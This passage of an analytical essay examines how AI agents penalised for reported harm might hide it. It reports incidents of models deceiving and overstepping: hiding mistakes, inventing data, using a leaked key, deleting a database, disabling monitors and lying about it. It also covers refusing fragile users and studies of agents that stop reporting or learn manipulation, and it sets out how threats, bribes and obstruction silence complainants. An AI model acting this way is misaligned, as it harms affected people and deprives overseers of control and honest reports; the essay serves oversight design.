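On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published reports of six incidents in which its models had misbehaved. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all six involved unreleased research models or training runs, so they provide little direct evidence about products that customers use. The incident most similar to the building assistant's omission of early starts involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote instructions during its training to hide mistakes and to invent missing data without saying so. It wrote them in the summaries that a model periodically makes of its history during a long task and then works from, so in effect it was leaving the instructions for itself. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* gives OpenAI's estimate that this happened in roughly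 2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries and in a much smaller share of those by GPT-6 Astra, a later model.

In another of the six cases, an internal model was answering questions about company earnings. It searched public code for leaked access keys, found one and used it. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up. OpenAI warned that the six are examples and do not measure how often its models misbehave.

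Nobody has shown that a penalty for harm caused any of these incidents. The invented earnings figures could partly be plain error, since language models often fill gaps with plausible content even when nothing rewards them for it. Error explains the summaries less well, because a written instruction to hide mistakes mentions both the mistakes and hiding them. But a reward for work that looks complete could be enough to produce such an instruction without a penalty for harm, much as Wen and colleagues' models became more misleading when their reward depended on looking right.

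The Replit case of July 2025 involved a product in use. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit when the agent deleted his live database, despite his instructions to change nothing. It then told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and got it back. No penalty for harm is known to have played a part, and an agent trying to avoid one would have had no reason to exaggerate the damage. More likely, the agent misunderstood how the system's recovery worked and stated its mistaken view with confidence. Lemkin also complained that the agent had covered up bugs with made-up data and false test results. Those complaints fit concealment better, though an agent that has learned to produce passing results could do the same without any regard to harm.

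In April 2026 an agent at the company PocketOS did damage and admitted it when asked. Here too, no penalty for harm is known to have been involved. The admission counts against the agent having hidden what it did, but it is weaker evidence about whether the agent would have volunteered the information, because an overseer who asks already suspects something. The confession also does not establish why the agent acted as it did, since a language model can compose a convincing explanation afterwards whether or not it is true.

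Error alone can cause this sort of damage. An entry in an incident database, OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), describes GPT-5.6 Sol deleting users' files and whole databases without their consent. The entry, whose text is AI-generated, attributes the losses to the model misreading instructions and permissions, and does not mention a cover-up. The same model wrote itself notes about hiding mistakes during training. Even when a model is known to conceal things, an investigator who finds a deleted database has to establish separately whether the agent tried to hide the deletion.

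## How can an agent keep complaints and alarms from being raised?

An agent that leaves harm out of its own reports escapes a penalty only while nobody else reports the harm. For example, neighbours kept awake by noise can complain, and a noise meter on the party wall can record the noise independently. An agent penalised for complaints and alarms can therefore also gain by preventing them from being raised.

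An agent can easily discourage complaints, without lying, by making them laborious to file. The assistant can ask each neighbour to open an account, attach a sound recording and fill in a new form for every bad night, and each demand looks like ordinary record-keeping. A customer-service chatbot that lost points whenever a customer asked for a member of staff would have the same incentive. It could make the telephone number hard to find and keep asking customers to rephrase the question. The overseer would probably still hear from the angriest people, but not from those with little time or a milder complaint.

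An assistant can use false reassurance to delay complaints. If it tells a neighbour every Monday that the loud phase ends on Friday, the job may be over before she decides to write. It can also falsely tell her that it has passed her complaint on, so she believes the overseer knows about the noise and sees no reason to write again.

The assistant can also pay for silence, for example by promising £100 to each neighbour who has not complained by the end of the job. A free hotel room would reduce the harm by giving a neighbour somewhere else to sleep, but the £100 depends only on her silence. Threats can be cheaper, because the assistant has to pay every neighbour who keeps quiet on every job, whereas a threat that works never has to be carried out and may cost nothing. Bribes and threats only work on people, but an agent with access to an instrument's settings can switch it off.

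### Why acting on every complaint can stop complaints

An overseer might expect to protect the neighbours by acting on every complaint and leaving the assistant alone otherwise. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, show how that policy can silence them. Their model has a principal who can intervene, an agent who may misbehave, and a monitor who sees what the agent does and can report it. In the building case these are the overseer, the assistant and a neighbour. The events happen in this order:

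1. The principal publicly commits to two probabilities, one for intervening after a complaint and one for intervening without a complaint.
2. The agent decides whether to misbehave, and tells the monitor how harshly he will punish her if the principal intervenes.
3. The monitor decides whether to complain.
4. The principal intervenes or not, according to the announced probabilities. The agent sees whether this happens, but not what the monitor said.

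Suppose the overseer sends an inspector whenever the neighbour complains, and only then. If an inspector arrives, the assistant knows that she complained. If the assistant has threatened to punish her whenever an inspector comes, and the punishment is bad enough, she keeps quiet. No inspector comes, so the assistant never has to carry out the threat. Because it expects this, it can threaten a punishment that it would lose a lot by carrying out.

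Random inspections make the threat harder to keep, because the assistant can't tell whether the neighbour asked for a given visit. To carry out the threat every time she complains, it has to punish her after every visit, including those that happen when she has said nothing.

A hypothetical example, with figures that are not Chassang and Padró i Miquel's, shows how large that price needs to be. Loud work saves the assistant 20 points. An inspector who finds loud work stops it, and the overseer deducts 40 points. The neighbour would welcome this, but the assistant has warned her that if an inspector ever comes, the builders will leave their skip across her drive for a month, which she would mind more than the noise. Blocking the drive also disrupts the job and costs the assistant another 80 points. Its expected losses from working loudly are

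with the threat: chance of inspection without a complaint × (40 + 80)

without the threat: chance of inspection after a complaint × 40

The assistant picks the smaller loss, and works loudly if that loss is below the 20 points it saves.

| Chance of inspection after a complaint | Chance of inspection without one | Loss with the threat | Loss without the threat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 40 | Loud work, no complaint |
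| 100% | 10% | 12 | 40 | Loud work, no complaint |
| 20% | 10% | 12 | 8 | Loud work, complaint |
| 60% | 30% | 36 | 24 | Quiet work, no complaint |
| 100% | 20% | 24 | 40 | Quiet work, no complaint |

With a 10% chance of a random inspection, the neighbour stays silent if the overseer acts on every complaint, but complains if the overseer acts on only one in five. At the lower rate, complaints do the assistant so little harm that suppressing them isn't worth the risk of having to block her drive. Acting on every complaint can also work, as the last row shows, but only with enough random inspections.

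The full model contains another reason to act on only some complaints. It assumes that if an inspector does come, the monitor is at least as well off having told the truth as having kept quiet, perhaps because the principal rewards correct reports. Let a be the value to her of an inspection she asked for, b its value if she had kept quiet, and λ the chance of inspection after a complaint divided by the chance without one. The smallest punishment that silences her is

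(λ × a − b) ÷ (λ − 1)

With a = 4 and b = 1, the values in an illustration by Chassang and Padró i Miquel, the punishment the agent has to threaten is 7 when λ is 2 and about 4.3 when λ is 10. When complaining barely changes the chance of an inspection, keeping quiet does little to protect someone who might complain from the punishment, so the agent has to threaten a worse one.

With the remaining payoffs in that illustration, the policy that prevents misconduct with the fewest random inspections acts on half of all complaints and inspects about 5.2% of agents without a complaint. If the principal acted on every complaint instead, it would need to inspect about 5.4% of those agents. Ignoring half the complaints therefore saves very few random inspections in this case. Chassang and Padró i Miquel acknowledge a risk that their model leaves out, which is that people may suspect a government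 of abetting corruption if it ignores complaints. They suggest acting on all complaints as one option.

More random inspection can make the assistant's behaviour worse. Suppose a quiet assistant also loses 15 points for the time each visit takes. If the overseer inspects after 60% of complaints and in 20% of cases without one, the assistant loses an average of 23 points by working quietly and 24 by working loudly, so it works quietly. If the overseer raises random inspections to 30%, the assistant loses 24.5 points by working quietly, so it goes back to working loudly. It still loses 24 points that way, because it lets the neighbour complain and the inspection rate after complaints has not changed.

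The protection also depends on what the assistant can see. If it had access to the overseer's inbox, it could read the complaint, and random visits would no longer protect the neighbour. The model also assumes that the agent will carry out his threats. On a single job, the assistant would gain nothing by giving up 80 points to take revenge after the inspector had left, so a neighbour might reasonably complain anyway. The threat is more believable from an agent that deals with the same people repeatedly. Having several neighbours does not fix the original policy. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that if the principal never intervenes without a complaint, an agent who gains from misconduct can still silence all the monitors without losing anything.

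### Getting people to complain before enforcing more

Four of the five policies in the table above produce no complaints, but the work is still loud under two of those four, which have a 100% chance of inspection after a complaint and a 0% or 10% chance without one. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove more generally that the number of complaints under any single policy is compatible with any amount of misconduct, from none to universal.

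Changes in the number of complaints can be more informative. The researchers advise finding a policy under which people are willing to complain, then raising both inspection rates in the same proportion until complaints fall. In the example, the overseer would start at 20% and 10%, receive complaints, and then triple both rates. Because the ratio between the rates stays the same, threatening the neighbour becomes no more attractive, so a fall in complaints has to come from a change in the work. If an overseer of many building jobs did this and the share of jobs with a complaint fell from 40% to 15%, at least 25% of all the jobs would have switched from loud to quiet work. The overseer would have to wait for assistants to adjust, since tripling both rates gives the neighbours themselves no new reason to complain or keep quiet.

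Chassang and Padró i Miquel offer an anecdote from British accounting. Until 2004, the panel that reviewed companies' accounts investigated only after a complaint, and it received about 4 complaints a year. It then began to investigate a significant number of firms each year whether or not anyone had complained, and complaints averaged 50 a year from 2005 to 2011. A firm's auditor is well placed to notice irregularities but risks losing the client by complaining. Routine investigations make it harder for the firm to tell whether its auditor complained. Chassang and Padró i Miquel treat the rise as only suggestive, because accounting standards were changing across Europe in the same period.

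A randomised experiment provides firmer evidence that cover matters. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) surveyed workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer by telephone. The survey covered 2,245 workers and asked about their direct supervisors, according to VoxDev, a development economics site. The researchers asked some workers directly. For others, the survey automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, so a recorded complaint did not prove that the worker had made one.

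| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Increase with random recording | Resulting rate, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1.5% | 290% | 5.9% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 271% | 6.7% |
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 45% | 14.4% |

Researchers can still estimate the true total when some answers are randomly recorded as complaints, because they know how often this happens. If a survey records 20% of "no" answers as complaints and shows complaints from 25% of workers, the true share of "yes" answers is (25 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20), or about 6%. Other attempts to reassure workers, by building rapport and removing information about a worker's team, did not increase reporting, according to a later abstract by González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues.

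The experiment supports the first half of the advice, that people report more when a report cannot be traced to them. It did not test whether stronger enforcement then reduces harassment. Deniability could also encourage some false accusations, which Chassang and Padró i Miquel include in their model. But the large increase in reports of physical harassment suggests that direct questions had missed much of it.

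### Rewards for having no injuries to report

Employers who try to reward safety can end up rewarding workers for not reporting injuries. Some give workers a bonus or a prize if they report few injuries or none. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, estimated from a survey that 22% of American manufacturers had such schemes in 2010. The schemes were more common where the injury rate also affected business. Among manufacturers doing contract work, 38% had one if potential clients had asked for their injury rates, compared with 13% if clients had not.

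Several of the experts and industry officials whom GAO interviewed suspected that these schemes discourage reports, especially when an injury is minor or easy to hide and the reward is large. They worried more about team rewards, because colleagues who would lose their bonus may press an injured worker to say nothing. The BP refinery in Texas City tied bonuses to low injury rates before the explosion of March 2005, which killed 15 workers and injured 180. An independent panel later found that workers there feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. This does not establish that the bonuses kept workers from reporting, or that unreported risks caused the explosion.

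GAO reviewed only two studies of how safety rewards affect the reporting of injuries, and both found no relationship. Only one, a survey of nurses, looked at rewards for low injury rates, while the other looked at rewards for safe behaviour. Both relied on workers' perceptions of reporting, which may differ from actual reporting. Researchers generally lack access to medical records, so they can't identify workers who were hurt but didn't report it. These findings are therefore weak evidence against the experts' suspicion, which itself rests largely on opinion.

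GAO found one study with signs of underreporting, though it concerned a deterrent rather than a reward. At a large retail chain, drug tests after accidents appeared to discourage reports of relatively minor injuries that were easy to hide. This is a problem for an overseer because small harms often warn of larger ones before much damage is done. GAO also concluded from the wider research that how an employer manages safety overall influences reporting more than any single scheme does.

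### AI agents that stop reporting to people

Overseers may ask AI agents to do a monitor's job by reporting what they see. The agents can stop reporting even if nobody threatens or bribes them. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to work as a small organisation. One copy of the model acted as chief executive and could hire up to eight others as specialists. They shared a message board and files, worked to a deadline, and received a common reward based on the result, with no separate credit for individual contributions.

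The researchers then tested ten saved versions of the model, from training step 50 to step 200, running each version 30 times in each of three invented situations. In one, the agents could take control from a human committee. In another, planted agents pressed the rest to join a cyberattack that would win them credit for an impossible task. In the third, engineers had to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report. The agents could also alert people outside the group.

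| Situation | Whom the agents could alert | Reporting at step 50 | Reporting later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | An independent inspector | 100% of runs | At most 7% from step 100 |
| Cyberattack | The evaluations team | 77% of runs | 20% at step 100, 0% from step 186 |
| Doctored safety report | A regulator | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 53% at step 200 |

The agents mostly kept their objections within the group, but they did not become more willing to do harm. None took control or joined the attack, and at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign at every stage. The agents also continued to notice the problem. In the cyberattack setting, at least one agent considered in its reasoning whether to alert the evaluations team in at least 97% of runs up to step 180, although this fell to 70% at step 200.

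These agents witnessed harm but did not suffer it. In the cyberattack they would have been reporting fellow agents, so the result is weak evidence about whether an injured person would complain. It is more relevant to plans to have AI agents watch one another. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded contact with anyone outside the organisation, but their experiments do not isolate that cause, and they did not train an agent working alone on the same tasks for comparison. The shared reward resembles the team bonuses that worried GAO's experts, but only partly, because the experiment did not test whether a report would have left the other agents worse off. The recovery in the safety-report case is also evidence against the idea that more training always means fewer reports.

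### Switching off automatic alerts

An automatic alert works even when nobody is willing to report a problem, but an agent may be able to switch it off. On 20 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two agents had each weakened its internal monitoring during a coding task. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that on 3 October an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off alerts meant for the company's security team. In the other case, which OpenAI discovered three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its monitoring program while moving code, then told the user that it had not.

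OpenAI, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), connects both actions to ordinary instructions. The first agent had been told not to send messages during an earlier search of the workplace chat, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. The second was trying to match a reference version of the program. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. According to Ghaffary's *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (2026), OpenAI named no outside party affected by the incidents.

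No penalty for harm is known to have been involved, and an agent that reads an instruction too broadly can disable an alarm even if it gains nothing by doing so. The false denial is harder to explain as a misread instruction, though the agent may have been mistaken about its own work. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation and was still assessing whether its models tend to evade monitoring specifically. It had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, which makes a one-off error less likely, but the motive is still unknown.

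TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026) reports that OpenAI has instructed an automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable this monitoring. The company is also working towards a rule that would shut down any task without a valid case for how it is monitored. Switching off the alerts would then end the task instead of letting it continue unobserved. OpenAI also plans paired evaluations, which could help show whether agents remove monitoring more readily than other code that obstructs them.

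## When does an agent avoid the people it might harm?

Avoidance means staying away from people or places where harm would be recorded. An agent can lower its penalty this way while leaving every alarm and complaints line working, because it deals with fewer people who are likely to use them. The building assistant did this when it stopped taking the neighbours' calls, including the one about the burst pipe. An agent that serves the public can do it on a larger scale by choosing whom to serve, and the people it turns away drop out of the figures that the overseer uses to judge it.

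### How the harm rate can fall while total harm rises

In this invented example, an AI adviser helps tenants who are behind on their rent. It earns 1 point for each tenant it helps and loses 10 points if that tenant is later evicted. Of the 1,000 tenants who ask for help, 900 have simple problems and 100 are ill, distressed or deep in debt. Among tenants with simple problems, 2% are evicted if they get help and 5% if they don't. Among the other 100, 20% are evicted if they get help and 50% if they don't.

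| Policy | Tenants helped | Evictions among them | Evictions per 100 helped | Evictions among tenants refused | All evictions | Adviser's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help everyone | 1,000 | 38 | 3.8 | 0 | 38 | 620 |
| Refuse the fragile | 900 | 18 | 2.0 | 50 | 68 | 720 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | none | 95 | 95 | 0 |

The adviser scores highest by refusing the fragile tenants. The overseer sees the eviction rate fall by almost half, but 30 more people lose their homes. The adviser gains by helping a tenant only if

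reward for helping > penalty × chance that harm registers

Helping a fragile tenant would earn the adviser 1 point and lose it 2 on average. This comparison leaves out how the tenant would fare without help. The adviser becomes more selective as the penalty rises. It helps everyone when the penalty is below 5 points per eviction and refuses everyone when it is above 50.

An agent penalised for complaints would consider how likely a person is to complain if harmed, so it would not necessarily avoid the most fragile people. It might readily serve someone who is easily hurt but never complains, and turn away a confident person who has complained before.

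If the overseer penalises the rate of harm instead of the number of cases of harm, the adviser can also lower its penalty by seeking out tenants with simple problems. Adding 1,000 of them would cut its rate from 3.8% to 2.9% without any change for the fragile tenants.

### Heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania

American heart surgeons faced a similar incentive in the early 1990s. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for bypass surgery, in which a surgeon routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both in November of that year. These "report cards" adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon could still protect a good rate by declining a patient who seemed likely to die.

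In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues studied the effects using Medicare records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. They compared the change in the two states with the change elsewhere to cancel out nationwide trends. They also compared bypass patients, whom surgeons could select, with everyone admitted for a heart attack. Hospitals have little control over which heart-attack patients they admit, because in an emergency patients usually go to the nearest hospital that can take them. The researchers measured how ill patients already were by their hospital spending and days in hospital during the previous year.

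Between 1990 and 1994, average spending on bypass patients in the year before their surgery fell by 7% in New York and Pennsylvania and hardly changed in the other states. After accounting for other factors, the researchers estimated that the report cards lowered the average severity of illness among bypass patients by 3.7% to 5.3%. They found no such fall among heart-attack patients, which suggests that surgeons were choosing healthier patients, not that the population's health had improved.

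The report cards may also have helped sicker patients, since they probably have more to gain from a good hospital. Heart-attack patients within each hospital became more alike, and the sicker ones increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which the researchers used as a stand-in for high-quality hospitals.

But sicker patients, those who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack, were harmed overall. The share readmitted with heart failure within a year rose by a little over 2 percentage points, on a base of 9.4%, and the share with another heart attack rose by roughly half a point, on a base of 5.5%. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points under one assumption about when the report cards took effect, but the increase was not statistically significant under the other. Healthier patients had more bypass operations and only a small health benefit. Average hospital spending rose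 by about 4%, but the rise was not significant when the researchers compared the two states only with their neighbours.

Sicker patients also received fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor opens a blocked artery from inside with a balloon, even though the report cards did not cover that procedure. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals became more cautious about all invasive treatment for sick patients, so avoidance may have spread beyond the operation the states measured.

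The study also shows how easily evaluators can miss this harm. When the researchers looked only at patients who had bypass surgery, as earlier studies had done, deaths within a year appeared to fall by about one percentage point. Among all heart-attack patients, they found no fall and weak evidence of a rise. The apparent improvement came from leaving out patients who did not have the surgery.

### Later evidence and a rival explanation

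Dranove and colleagues warned that they had measured only short-run effects, covering at most the first four years of the programmes. Over a longer period, weak surgeons might stop operating and others might improve. There is some evidence that weak surgeons stop. MDedge, a medical news site, describes a study of New York from 1989 to 2002 in which surgeons with poor grades were more likely to retire or stop practising.

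Other studies found improvement sooner. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, cite a 41% fall in New York's risk-adjusted bypass deaths between 1989 and 1992, from 4.17% to 2.45%. Patient selection could explain part of this, and *Cardiac surgery report cards* notes that deaths also fell in states that did not monitor quality. But research summarised by AHRQ, a US health agency, found that unadjusted death rates among Medicare bypass patients fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationwide. Elderly people in New York also became more likely to have the operation, though sicker patients could still be worse off if the additional operations went to healthier ones, as Dranove and colleagues found.

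The results of a study of individual hospitals are harder to explain by selection alone. NBER's *Medical Report Cards and Hospital Quality* found that hospitals New York had flagged for high mortality reduced their risk-adjusted death rate by 1.2 percentage points over the next 12 months, when the average rate was 2.55%. They also lost about a tenth of their bypass patients, all of them healthier. If the hospitals had mainly been turning away the sick, they should have lost sicker patients. Some of the improvement may have been chance, though, since a hospital flagged after an unlucky year will tend to do better in the next.

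Chen and Meinecke (2012), in *Do Healthcare Report Cards Cause Providers to Select Patients and Raise Quality*, questioned whether surgeons had selected patients at all, since patients may instead have chosen different surgeons. To separate the two explanations, they studied a period in Pennsylvania when providers had reason to improve their figures but patients could not yet see them. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) reports that they found no selection by providers then, and only a very small fall in mortality. However, the incentive to select may have been weaker before the public could see the results. Patients' choices also cannot fully explain the earlier finding unless they changed who had surgery, because moving patients between hospitals in the same state does not change how ill the state's bypass patients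 are on average.

Surgeons' own answers suggest that they avoided some high-risk patients. Leivaditis and colleagues describe a survey in which 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally risky patient with a torn aorta. The state published results for bypass surgery but not for aortic repair.

Doctors' treatment choices changed after New York began leaving patients in cardiogenic shock out of its published figures in 2006. In this condition, the heart suddenly cannot pump enough blood. Among heart-attack patients who had it, the share who received PCI, a group of procedures that includes angioplasty, rose from 30.5% to 39.7%, according to Relias Media's *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting*. Their death rate in hospital fell from 47.1% to 35.5%, though deaths also fell in the states used for comparison.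 After adjustment for differences between patients, PCI use rose 28% in New York and 9% in the comparison states, according to Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016). New York's rate stayed below theirs throughout, so the exemption did not remove the whole gap, and public reporting may not have caused all of it.

Report cards may therefore have improved care for many patients while making it harder for some of the sickest to get treatment. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) notes that reviews of public reporting find mostly positive effects on patients' outcomes, but that the studies differ too much for firm conclusions.

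### AI systems that turn people away

A chatbot can choose whom it helps by refusing requests or sending people elsewhere. Suppose a woman writes that building noise has kept her awake for a month and she feels desperate, and asks for help with a letter to the council. A chatbot that is penalised when conversations with distressed people go badly could give her a crisis line number and decline to write the letter. The crisis line may be what she needs most if she is in danger, but if she is just exhausted and angry, she still has no letter, and an overseer reading the conversation may find nothing to mark as harm.

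Language models sometimes refuse harmless requests because they resemble dangerous ones, which researchers call over-refusal. This alone does not show that a model is avoiding a penalty. A model can learn excessive caution by imitating refusals in its training examples, and a separate filter can block a message because of a single word. To link refusals to a penalty for harm, researchers need to compare otherwise identical agents with and without the penalty. *The Helpful Agent Problem* makes such a comparison and reports one safe favour that went undone, but the favour was for another agent, so it is weak evidence about how chatbots treat distressed people.

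Researchers could also keep the request the same and change only how likely the user seems to complain. If a model refused more often when the user mentioned a past complaint, this would suggest it was avoiding reports of harm rather than danger to the user.

A chatbot user who is refused help may have fewer alternatives than a heart patient who is turned away. Some of the sicker heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania went to teaching hospitals. If several companies train their chatbots with similar penalties, those chatbots may all refuse the same user.

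### When keeping away is the right response

An agent should keep away when its involvement would leave the person worse off than the alternatives would. If a neighbour asks a building's AI assistant how to rewire a damp wall, it should send her to an electrician, because its advice could kill her. It has no such reason to ignore a call about a burst pipe when it can send a plumber. A penalty for measured or reported harm doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it depends on the risk of getting involved and not on what happens if the agent does nothing.

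Overseers can struggle to tell whether a refusal was right. *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients* describes a heart unit that did not operate on 12.8% of the patients referred to it. Surgeons thought two thirds of those they turned down were too high-risk. These patients were more likely to die over the next two years than those who had surgery, but they were already sicker, and nobody knows how they would have fared with an operation.

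### Adjusting the penalty for risk

Risk adjustment tries to remove the reason to refuse fragile people by penalising an agent only for harm above the expected level:

adjusted penalty = penalty per case × (registered cases − expected cases)

In the tenants example, the overseer would expect 20% of fragile tenants to lose their homes even with help. If the adviser helps fragile tenants and 20% of them lose their homes, its adjusted penalty for them is zero on average. It still earns a point for each tenant it helps, so it now does best by helping everyone.

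This stops working when the agent knows more about people's risks than the overseer. Suppose half the fragile tenants have a 35% chance of eviction with help and the other half have a 5% chance, but the overseer's formula gives them all 20%. If the adviser can tell them apart, it expects to lose 10 × (0.35 − 0.20) = 1.5 points by helping a tenant from the riskier half, which is more than the one point it earns, so it will refuse those 50 people and help the rest. Doctors can have the same advantage, because they see the patient as well as the data. The heart unit's surgeons turned down many patients whom a standard risk score rated as fairly low-risk, which suggests they used information the score lacked.

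Dranove and colleagues explain that even a formula that is right on average can discourage a cautious provider from treating sick patients. Results for these patients vary more, and a few unlucky deaths can damage a surgeon's reputation much more than a few lucky survivals improve it. This would not deter an agent that simply maximises its average score, but it might deter a company from letting its agent serve fragile people.

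Dranove and colleagues also argue that weaker providers have a particular reason to avoid sick patients. Good and bad surgeons get similar results with healthy patients, so a bad surgeon who treats only healthy patients is harder to identify. *Why are health care report cards so bad (good)?* (Chen, 2011) shows in a theoretical model that good providers may also turn patients away to signal their quality, if doctors refer different mixes of patients to different providers. When all providers face the same mix, report cards in the model reveal quality without causing providers to select their patients. An overseer comparing several AI agents could apply this result by assigning cases to them at random.

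Risk adjustment also gives the agent a reason to exaggerate risk. Healthcare Economist's *Are high-quality cardiac surgeons less likely to operate on high-risk patients* (2007) discusses a study in which better surgeons took on more high-risk patients, and suggests that these surgeons may have been more likely to wrongly record patients as high-risk. If the tenants' adviser writes the notes that the overseer uses to estimate risk, it can describe a simple case as desperate, so that more evictions are allowed before the overseer penalises it.

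### Counting the people refused

The overseer can instead count harm among everyone who asked for help, whether or not the agent helped them. If the adviser loses 10 points for each eviction among the 1,000 tenants, it scores 620 by helping everyone and 220 by refusing the fragile tenants. It still has a reason to refuse people it would harm. If a tenant has a 50% chance of eviction without help and 65% with the adviser's help, refusing her saves 1.5 points on average, which is more than the one point the adviser would earn by helping her. A flat penalty for every refusal would be easier to apply, but it could push the adviser to take on tenants like her.

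The equivalent for hospitals would be to report on all patients with an illness rather than only those who have a particular operation. Dranove and colleagues call for studies of whether this would correct the shortcomings of operation-based report cards. California and Wisconsin already published death rates by illness, and the researchers found no robust evidence that this changed who received surgery. Heart-failure rates among heart-attack patients in the two states fell by 0.6 percentage points relative to other states without report cards. These results are only mildly encouraging, because the two states used less detailed data and the researchers doubted that the reports influenced doctors much.

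Following up with people the adviser refused takes work, and it misses anyone who never asked for help. The adviser could exploit this by putting a notice on its first page that the service is unsuitable for people with serious debts. The overseer could prevent that by counting evictions among all tenants in the city who are behind on their rent, since the adviser cannot choose who belongs to that group. But if there are 50,000 such tenants and the adviser deals with 1,000, rents and wages will affect the number of evictions far more than the adviser does, and the penalty will give it little guidance.

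An overseer that counts refusals must also decide how much of the later harm to blame on the agent. Some of the tenants would have lost their homes even with help, and others may have found a better adviser after being refused. To penalise the agent only for the difference its refusal made, the overseer would have to estimate what would have happened if the agent had helped, which it can't observe for anyone the agent turned away.

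## How can an agent change people's reactions and leave the harm in place?

An agent can lower its penalty by changing how people react to harm, even if it serves everyone who asks and leaves every complaints line open. The building assistant would do this if it convinced the neighbours that all drilling is this loud. Researchers first argued about the reverse version of this problem, over a plan to reward machines for making people happy.

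### Smiles without happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed that machines should learn from human happiness instead of obeying fixed laws, because he worried that a very intelligent machine would look for loopholes in the laws. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this recognition permanently into more capable machines and use it to reward them when people were happy and penalise them when people were unhappy.

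Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected that such a machine could produce expressions of happiness without making anyone happy. Hibbard (2003), in the email *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quotes his examples of a euphoria drug and vast numbers of tiny mannequins. Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would learn what human happiness involves, including family, food, freedom and friends, and try to promote it over the long term. He wrote that he loved hearing happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

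That answer addresses the machine's knowledge, but the objection is about its incentives. Even if an agent understands what makes people happy, it gains as much from a false smile as from a real one when its reward depends on their facial expressions.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, described two ways the plan could fail. First, the recogniser might learn the wrong rule, since many rules fit the same labelled photographs and some would count a microscopic model of a smiling face as a smile. Hibbard replied that engineers able to build such a machine could also build a recogniser that would not make so obvious a mistake. Second, even with a perfect recogniser, a powerful machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Yudkowsky added that the machine would seem to work well while it was weak, because it could then get smiles only by pleasing people.

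Hibbard (2012) later conceded something close to this. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, he wrote that the machine would maximise its reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the claim about tiny smiling faces was wrong, but considered it moot.

The same objection applies to penalties for signs of distress, which Hibbard's plan already included. If a penalty for frowns is the only incentive, the agent's task is even easier. It doesn't have to make anyone smile, only keep them from frowning, and a sedative could do that. Hibbard had warned in 2001 that maximising average happiness might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people. A penalty for distress has the same flaw, because people show no distress once they are dead.

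An assistant that calms a neighbour who is angry about drilling reduces some of the harm, because her distress is part of it. But she is then less likely to ask for the drilling to stop.

### Training on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what language models learn when their training depends on users' reactions. The researchers mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been safety-trained. Other language models played the users and rated its answers from 1 to 10. In each round of training, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down. Low ratings are a harm signal, so the thumbs down worked like a penalty on that signal.

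| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as gamble or steal, and likes encouragement | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if it had not tried |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, and gives higher ratings after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user towards it |
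| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds, and Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling addiction was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called her plan clever and told her how to keep anyone from noticing.

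The booking setting is closest to the neighbours' case. The user is harmed by not getting a ticket, and her disappointment is a sign of that harm. If the model asks whether she really wants to visit New York in this weather, she may stop wanting the ticket and feel no disappointment. In the therapy setting, the model mostly exploited reactions that were already a poor guide to harm. Williams and colleagues call all this "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to people, which their experiments did not measure.

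### Finding the vulnerable users

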